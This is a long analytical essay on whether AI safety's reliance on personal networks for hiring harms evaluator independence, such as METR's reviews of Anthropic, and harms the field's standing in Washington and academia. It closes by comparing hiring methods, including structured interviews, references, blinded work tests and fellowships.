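One interview can't show how common this silence is, and a survey would probably undercount it, because people who fear for their references have reason to be careful with surveys too. The former OpenAI employee who told Transformer about the company's publication rules had a similar fear, and asked for anonymity because of concerns about professional retaliation. The writer who criticised effective altruism's reliance on personal connections in 2022 also thought that friendship makes people slower to notice flaws in a friend's views in the first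 place.

Evaluators depend on companies in a similar way. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back, and Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard can't deal with this pressure. Gyges expected the pressure to affect METR, whose staff would know that Anthropic could remove them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR nevertheless criticised Anthropic repeatedly in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because there were problems with the sample size, questions and framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably.

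The most striking criticism concerned Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

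The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So the August report had understated how close the company was to the threshold, and METR said so publicly despite having many friends in the industry.

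In a longer assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She read the public results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its formal threshold for dramatic acceleration.

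Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's researchers had not expected substantial acceleration, and that another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. This looks like an error that several well-connected people shared. Better data corrected it because they were willing to believe the data when they saw it.

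There are reasons not to give the episode too much weight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and did, but readers still have to trust METR for much of the argument, so any doubt about its independence is more serious.

The main finding was also partly welcome to Anthropic. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be pleased by news of faster progress. The complaint about the August report's wording is better evidence of independence, since a company doesn't benefit from a complaint that it told the public less than it knew. A finding that Anthropic should not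 release a profitable model would be a harder test of independence.

One published criticism isn't enough to estimate how many flaws METR missed, but it does disprove the claim that evaluators with friends at a company will never criticise it in public.

### Did closeness provide the access?

METR could compare the two versions of the August report only because it saw the private one. For the longer assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace.

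Anthropic plausibly allowed this partly because it knew the people involved. A company is more likely to show its secrets to someone it trusts to keep them and to understand what they mean. But that trust could have come from working together, without any friendship. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. One of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October under much tighter terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After several such reviews, Anthropic had good evidence of how METR behaved, regardless of any friendships between their staff.

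Anthropic has also offered access to organisations from outside the community, so close personal ties are evidently not required. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a large consultancy, to embed evaluators in the company, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and has begun discussions with Hugging Face.

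Shared staff and friendships might still affect what an evaluator notices once inside. If METR and Accenture examined the same question separately and published their answers, outsiders could begin to see what each misses. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, and METR's staff have spent much longer studying advanced models.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisor. A legal right of access would make good relations with the company much less important and would let an evaluator employ people whom nobody at Anthropic had met. The evaluator would probably still want some staff who had worked at an AI company, because it would need their expertise to interpret the data.

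## Does it weaken the field's standing with governments and mainstream science?

Even an evaluator with a legal right to enter an AI company needs officials and scientists to believe its findings. Most of them can't check those findings themselves. A senator who hears that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon will want to know who made the claim, how that person got the job and who pays them. Legitimacy here means that people outside the network accept that it chose its experts fairly and that those experts deserve trust.

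Critics say that AI safety makes its advice easy to dismiss by filling posts from a small circle. How advisers are hired doesn't determine whether their advice is right, but even good advice achieves little if nobody trusts the adviser. This is a drawback of network hiring only if outsiders object to how the field picks people, and not just to its money, its beliefs or the laws it wants.

### Donor-funded fellows in Washington

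The complaint reached a wide audience in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of a senator who wanted the government to license AI companies.

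Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, and that licences would protect the biggest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows might help write laws affecting both companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

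Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing them. However, Politico found an August 2022 document in which the foundation said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Sharing the funder's concerns may therefore have helped an early applicant, but was not required.

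The programme carried on. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time, and by the end of 2025 Horizon's programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, according to Horizon's own review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. These placements are weak evidence of trust, because an office gives up little by accepting a fellow whose salary somebody else pays. Many fellows later received permanent job offers, which are better evidence.

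In late 2025, the Examiner's article renewed the complaint, this time over limits that many effective altruists support on selling advanced computer chips to China. One fellow had worked in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill on chip sales. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon answered that host offices decide what fellows work on, and a person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of both effective altruism and the chip controls.

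A White House appointment fits the definition of network-based hiring much better than the fellowships do. Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined the Biden administration in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes records showing that he hired Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a project at the same think tank, to help write AI policy. Almost all of the think tank's money had come from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan then helped design the chip controls, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

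Senator Ted Cruz had complained to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows on such arrangements might be serving their organisations' funders. Buchanan said he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so these ties don't prove that anyone took instructions. Matheny had probably seen enough of Buchanan's work to judge it well, but outsiders had only his word for that and had reason to wonder who else he had considered.

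### The House science committee's letter

In December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). They praised NIST's efforts but worried that the institute would pay outside organisations whose research might not be transparent (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, 2023). They also criticised NIST for planning research grants without announcing a competition.

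The members did not name the organisations, but Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that one was RAND, a large think tank that Matheny now ran. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. In a footnote, the members cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

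In a later version of the story, RAND said the committee had misrepresented it. NIST said it would respond through the appropriate channels, according to a WIRED article carried by AIPressRoom. Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, though WIRED could not tell whether the letter had prompted the request.

This episode is the critics' best evidence. The signatories came from both parties, wanted NIST to do the work, and objected directly to how it was choosing whom to fund. Their complaint didn't turn them against the institute. One of them, the Republican Jay Obernolte, later sponsored a bill to write its successor into law, and the committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the letter was about research grants rather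 than jobs, and holding a competition would have addressed only part of the complaint. If RAND had won, the members could still have objected that its report lacked peer review.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo intended to appoint Paul Christiano to the institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

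Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists considered Christiano "extremely qualified" to study whether AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as President Biden had ordered the institute to do. The order also set tight deadlines, so Kaushik thought people should welcome quick hiring. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical dangers, and said it would be a shame if the appointment drove the best of them away.

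The report relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation", who may not have worked at NIST. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the news site Ars Technica, which described the staff opposition as rumoured. The institute announced Christiano as its head of AI safety the following month. He had strong technical credentials, having pioneered a method now widely used to train AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He still had a senior post at the institute's successor in late 2025, almost a year into the term of a president whose views on AI were very different from his predecessor's.

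If the report was accurate, the appointment lost the field some goodwill among government scientists, partly because of how it was made. An advertised competition would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but not the objection that an effective altruist could not be objective.

### The US centre's directors

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government. The following April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, but replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished onboarding. The department told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) only that it had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that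 the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

Burns's removal shows that someone can lose a government job because of a connection to a leading safety-minded company. But Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. The White House would presumably have objected just as strongly to someone Anthropic had hired through an advertisement.

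Fall had a much more conventional background for a government scientist. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, held senior posts in naval research and spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE. Yet he resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the director of NIST would take over temporarily.

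The centre also lost much of its public voice. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent in June, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test results. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president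 would bring it more money.

These are serious threats to the centre's credibility, but they come from political control and have little to do with who recommended whom. Replacing a researcher from Anthropic with a career science administrator didn't prevent them.

### The UK institute

Politico said much the same about Britain in 2023, writing that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The two governments' institutes have since fared very differently. The American centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

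The UK AI Security Institute advertises heavily and placed 215 of the job postings in Weronika Zurek's three-year dataset. Those postings were public, but they appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board, which attracts people already interested in the field. The institute has recruited from both inside and outside the network. Jasmine Wang led a team there before joining OpenAI, while Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in autumn 2025, had been head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

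Government policy is enough to explain why the British and American institutes fared differently: the British government wanted a large safety institute, while the Trump administration was suspicious of the whole idea. More open recruitment may also have protected the British institute, but a comparison of only two countries can't establish that. A director from the intelligence services may reassure officials who distrust effective altruists, and public advertisements make it harder to accuse an employer of favouring friends, although they don't show who got the jobs.

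### The campaign against effective altruism

The attacks became much louder in September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Scribner (2026) explains in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the administration thought the movement's views would make the United States fall behind China.

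Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argue that opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit wider fears about AI before those fears led to new laws. The movement was an easy target. In its own 2024 survey, about 69% of members were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, and their average age was 32. Recruiting through friends may make these figures hard to change. But the survey covered effective altruists in general, many of whom have nothing to do with AI.

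Other critics used personal and financial ties to cast doubt on particular warnings. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, traced the backers of organisations that publicise AI's dangers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and warned of human extinction. Goertzel (2026), also an AI researcher, replied in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before joining the company. Goertzel thought the group had helped orchestrate the publicity, although he accepted that the fear was sincere and that Coxon was technically very able.

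Coxon's connections are a reason to check whether the resignation was as spontaneous as it seemed. They are not evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. But most people who saw the warning could not assess the technical argument, and they may have found an account of Coxon's friends more persuasive than a rebuttal.

Hostile writers can also attack the field without mentioning jobs. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, focused on donors and complained that nearly all their political money went to Democrats. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. No change in recruitment would satisfy either critic.

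### What academics think of the field

Scientists' doubts are older and have more to do with how the field works. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Some of the bad reputation comes from LessWrong, where many safety researchers publish. Serious technical work appears there beside posts on transhumanism and arguments about what imaginary AIs might do. Krueger wrote on the forum that some established researchers conclude its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", a joking name for the stage when people know little but feel very sure of themselves. Others have the more specific complaint, mentioned earlier, that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering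 known methods.

Krueger's list of the reasons researchers give for avoiding academic venues suggests how hiring could contribute. Some say they don't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they are too busy and nobody wants to do it. But one reason, that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, concerns the network. An organisation that has hired most of the people whose opinions it values has little incentive to write for anyone else. Academics then find its work unfamiliar and poorly referenced, and trust it less, which gives the organisation even less reason to write for them.

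The researchers also have good reasons to publish quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the leading AI models may have changed. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough have used ChatGPT to do their reviewing that ICML, a major conference, published a statement condemning the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers online before review. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually already seen a conference's important papers on Twitter.

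AI safety therefore resembles the rest of machine learning in avoiding slow journals. Who reads and criticises the work afterwards matters more. A paper that circulates among thousands of machine learning researchers may get tougher scrutiny than one that a journal sends to two reviewers. A forum post read mainly by the writer's colleagues may get thoughtful comments but is unlikely to reach a specialist who remembers the same method from a paper published ten years ago.

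Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and long training earn scientists public trust, and that AI safety gave up this inherited legitimacy when it built its own institutions. It cites a survey in which the great majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, but the survey doesn't show that peer review is the reason. Politicians do seem to care about peer review, since the House members singled out its absence in the RAND report.

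Academics also disagree about who counts as an AI safety expert. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They point out that a field's boundaries affect which researchers take part in political discussions. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) notes that an AI model could be safe by one definition and unsafe by another, because some laws focus on mass casualties and others on everyday discrimination.

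This matters for recruitment because a government that wants AI safety experts will ask existing ones for recommendations. They may recommend excellent researchers and still leave out everyone who studies algorithmic discrimination. The excluded researchers would then object to both the field's narrow definition of safety and its way of choosing people, and it would be hard to say which objection came first. Raji's complaint to Politico that the network was "so homogenous in their ideology" combines both objections.

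### Would open competition have satisfied the critics?

One way to separate the causes is to ask which complaints would have disappeared if the same people had got the same posts through well-run open competitions.

| Episode | Main complaint | Would open competition have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows | A donor with ties to AI companies pays people who help write laws | Mostly no |
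| Buchanan's White House post | An official hired a colleague from a donor-funded think tank | Partly |
| House science committee's letter | NIST planned awards without a competition, in a field with weak peer review | Largely |
| Christiano's appointment | Officials rushed and concealed the hiring of an effective altruist | Partly |
| Burns's removal | He had worked for Anthropic | No |
| Attacks in September 2026 | The movement's ideology, money and support for regulation | No |

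The Horizon Institute for Public Service took open applications for its 2026 fellowship and assessed people with written questions, interviews and short paid work tests. Critics continued to attack it over its donors and its founders' previous jobs. An organisation that selects people openly can evidently still look like part of a closed network if its funding comes from inside that network.

Disclosure and more varied funding might therefore do more for the field's standing than changes in hiring. Some donors have moved in this direction. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. The transfer didn't stop the attacks of 2026, but by then the administration was disputing the whole idea of AI safety.

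The objections still deserve to be taken seriously, even though some people use them cynically. The critics who objected to procedure were mostly people the field could hope to persuade, such as a committee that wanted the institute to succeed and scientists at the agency running it. Those who objected to ideology had usually made up their minds. Open recruitment could gain the trust of the procedural critics even if it made no difference to the others.

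### Standing that rose despite the ties

AI safety has gained acceptance in universities as the field's personal ties have become better known, which suggests that those ties have not greatly damaged its reputation. Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no shortage of interested students. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

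AI's rapid progress probably explains most of this trend, because it made the subject harder to ignore. A professor who starts a safety group may still think that the older organisations do careless work, and may be glad to compete with them for students. So the trend shows that network hiring hasn't kept AI safety out of universities, but it doesn't show that universities trust the network.

Public opinion is also ambiguous, because many people may share the movement's fears without having any opinion of its members. Nolan and Forlini cite a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that by November the movement was answering accusations of cult-like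 behaviour and alarmism.

The midterm elections that month were another test. By June, groups wanting stricter rules for AI had spent nearly $28 million and those wanting looser ones $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The industry side later spent far more. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combined the campaign groups of the cryptocurrency and AI industries and found that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed also lost. Public First, which campaigns for AI safety, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

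Public First had an obvious interest in reading the results that way, and the losing candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on the issue alone. The elections show that candidates could still support AI safety and win after months of attacks on effective altruists. They are not evidence that voters approved of how safety organisations choose their staff, since hardly any voter will have considered it.

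A survey experiment could get closer to an answer. Researchers could give legislative staff, government scientists and academics the same report on an AI model's dangers, telling some that its authors had won their jobs in an open competition and others that former colleagues had recommended them. They could separately vary who paid for the report and whether it called for regulation. If the funder and the policy changed readers' trust but the hiring method did not, critics would need to base their main objection to network hiring on something other than lost trust.

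## Which hiring methods keep the information without the exclusion?

An employer that hired only through open rounds would answer some of the field's critics, but it would lose what trusted colleagues know about candidates. How much that loss matters depends on how many more people the employer would see and how accurately it could judge them.

### More candidates or better assessment?

Suppose an employer scores n candidates and hires the one with the highest score. The expected quality of that person is

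average quality of the pool + r × m(n)

with quality in standard deviations. The accuracy of the assessment, r, is the correlation between a candidate's score and their true quality, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect judgment. The last term, m(n), is how far above average the best of n people can be expected to be. It is 1.16 for five people, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500.

The table compares five people whom colleagues know well with larger groups of strangers. The accuracy figures are invented.

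| Candidates | Accuracy (r) | Both groups equally good on average | Known candidates 0.2 better on average | Known candidates 0.5 better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 known | 0.7 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| 50 strangers | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 500 strangers | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50 strangers | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

If known candidates and strangers are equally good on average, hiring through the network gives better results than a crude search among 50 strangers, slightly worse results than the same search among 500, and clearly worse results than a careful assessment of 50. To match that assessment with five names, colleagues' judgment would need an accuracy of 0.97. But if the known candidates are half a standard deviation better on average, the network does better in every comparison, and a lead of 0.31 standard deviations is enough to match the best alternative.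 Defenders of network hiring therefore rely at least as much on the claim that the people they know are unusually good as on the claim that they know them well.

The table also suggests that employers should improve their assessments before they look for more applicants. Going from 50 strangers to 500 adds 0.24 when accuracy is 0.3. Raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 with the same 50 people adds 0.45.

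The formula assumes that quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, that each candidate's quality is independent of the others', and that the top scorer accepts the job. It ignores the cost of assessment. Some of these assumptions favor the network. For example, if the quality of the five known candidates varies only 70% as much as the strangers', the network's 0.81 falls to 0.57. The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same as the number of applications grows, which favors the open round, because someone reading 500 applications will probably judge each less accurately than someone reading 50.

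An employer can also combine methods. Suppose it reads 500 applications with an accuracy of 0.3, then gives the best 20 a test with an accuracy of 0.5. If the mistakes in the two stages are unrelated, the person with the highest test score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. That is better than any figure in the table, and it takes only 20 tests. The employer could include its five acquaintances among the 20 and compare their scores with the others'.

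### How accurate are the usual methods?

Psychologists have spent decades correlating candidates' scores with their later job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed this research in 2022 and lowered most of the standard estimates from 1998. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets out the practical consequences. In the table, the "low end" is the accuracy that nine in ten settings should exceed, and the last column applies the formula to the 2022 averages.

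| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end | Expected quality of the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same prepared questions and the interviewers score the answers on the same scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation, and is less than half as accurate by the 2022 estimates. A director who relies on conversation would learn more from an hour of prepared questions, at almost no extra cost.

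The estimates fell mainly because of a change to a statistical correction. A test looks less predictive among people an employer has already selected, because the weakest candidates are missing, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. They had based the size of the adjustment on studies in which employers used the test to choose staff. But in about 80% of the studies they adjusted, researchers had given the test to existing employees whom the employer had chosen in some other way. The test had screened out nobody in those studies, and Sackett and colleagues argue that the large adjustment was usually a mistake.

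Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the new ranking "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. They object that without the adjustment, one method may appear better than another only because fewer weak candidates were missing from its studies. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered earlier critics with a 1984 review of cognitive ability tests. The average correlation was 0.34 among existing employees and 0.26 among people the employer had chosen using the test, which suggests that the second group had a narrower range of scores.

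Employers can act before the dispute is settled, because structured interviews beat unstructured ones on both the 1998 and the 2022 figures, and work tests and job knowledge tests rank well above years of experience on both. These figures are averages, though. The accuracy of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across most settings, so a badly designed one can be less accurate than an ordinary conversation. Sackett and colleagues recommend using the averages to identify promising methods, not to predict how well a method will work for a particular employer.

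No single method comes near the 0.7 listed for colleagues' judgment in the first table, though nobody has measured how accurate that judgment is after a year of working together. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a structured interview and five other measures, including tests of ability and integrity, together reach 0.61.

Nearly all of this research measures performance by supervisors' ratings. That is a particular weakness for AI safety, where results arrive slowly and supervisors may give high ratings to people who agree with them.

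There is less research on references. Pooled studies give an average correlation of about 0.15, or 0.32 after the kind of adjustments that are in dispute, and highly structured references do consistently better than loose ones. Structure also makes references fairer. The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* describes research in which letters about women contained more faint praise and hedging, such as "needs minimal supervision". The bias did not appear when referees filled in a structured questionnaire.

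Reference checks take little enough time that employers can keep them. *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, estimates that a structured telephone call takes about 20 minutes and recommends at least three calls per candidate, preferably when only a handful of finalists remain. Three calls for each of four finalists would take about four hours. References can still expose a serious problem at that stage, and candidates unknown in the field have already had a chance to show what they can do.

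### Asking people you know less well

An employer can also keep hiring through its network but widen it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for finding work, because close friends tend to hear about the same jobs.

Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on LinkedIn in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*. LinkedIn had randomly varied the algorithm that suggests new contacts, so some users saw more suggestions of people with whom they shared few contacts. Over five years, the experiments covered more than 20 million people, who made about two billion new connections and started about 600,000 new jobs. Moderately weak ties led to the most moves to a contact's employer, more than either strong ties or ties between people with almost no mutual contacts.

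This is much stronger evidence than a survey of how people found their jobs, because chance determined who saw which suggestions. But Rajkumar and colleagues measured only whether people changed jobs, not how well they did the new job. A weak tie may also have told someone about a vacancy without recommending them.

The experiment supports AI safety employers asking former colleagues in government, universities or other industries, as well as the usual friends, to pass on a vacancy. The former colleagues know less about each candidate, but if an employer replaces five names from a close circle with 15 from a wider one, and accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the expected quality of the person chosen is 0.87, almost the same as before. The employer gains more if it uses the wider circle only to find candidates and then tests them itself.

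### Blinded work tests

A work test is blinded if the marker doesn't know who wrote each answer. Blinding directly addresses the worry that employers overrate people they know, and it adds little work because someone only has to remove the names. Marking 20 tests takes 20 hours in total if two people each spend half an hour on every test.

*Perhaps the highest leverage meta-skill* (Woods and Amber Dawn, 2022), a guide for effective altruist employers, recommends tests that copy the job as closely as possible. When Woods was hiring for a recruitment agency, candidates had to interview Woods for a pretend job. The guide is based on experience and promotes that agency, but its advice on test design agrees with research by Sackett and colleagues, who found that measures built around a particular job generally predict performance better than general tests of ability or personality.

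Employers sometimes test the wrong thing. One person told Linnik and Ismaili about a test that focused on different skills from those emphasised in the job description. Candidates can also have AI do a take-home test, so the employer needs either to supervise the test or to allow AI and then question candidates about their answers. In a small field, a marker may recognise a friend's ideas even when the test is anonymised.

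Blinding can also remove information that would have helped an outsider. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a French experiment in which firms that agreed to receive anonymous résumés became less likely to interview candidates from minorities. These firms may have been unusually well disposed towards such candidates, and could no longer make allowances for gaps in their careers. A work test gives markers less reason to make allowances, but a newcomer's answer may lack the field's vocabulary. The employer could give every candidate a few pages of background and tell markers to ignore terminology.

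Nobody has published a test of blinding at an AI safety organisation. An employer could run one by giving the same answers to two markers, showing the names to only one, and checking whether that marker gives acquaintances higher scores than the other does.

### Paid trials and fellowships

A work trial lets the employer see how someone responds to criticism, asks for help and decides what to do next. The four-week trials that some of MATS's interviewees favoured would produce less research than a fellowship. Trials for three finalists would require 12 weeks' pay and a lot of a senior person's time, so they make sense only after cheaper methods have shortened the list.

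Like on-site work tests, a full-time trial shuts out many people with jobs or visa problems. Paying candidates only partly solves this, because somebody with a family may not want to resign for a one-in-three chance of a job. A few paid evenings or a remote project would reach more people, but the employer would learn less about them. Short trials also favour candidates who already have context. An employer could allow for this by comparing each person's first week with their last.

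Fellowships give more time to observe people and have opened the field to many newcomers, but they can also exclude people. Weronika Zurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that research fellowships with acceptance rates below 3% are harder to get into than Ivy League universities. Some of these fellowships still take fewer people than they have room for.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places. Even a perfect selection process would turn away 70 of the best 100. A process with an accuracy of 0.3 would admit only about eight of them and turn away the other 92. An employer that recruits only former fellows will never consider the people it rejected.

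The fellowships' preference for research skills also affects who leads organisations. Zurek notes that founders usually need credibility to get funding or a place in an incubator, and they typically earn it through a research career. More programmes for managers and experienced professionals would help. Employers could also reserve some places on each shortlist for people who have never done a fellowship.

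### Evaluations that strangers can read

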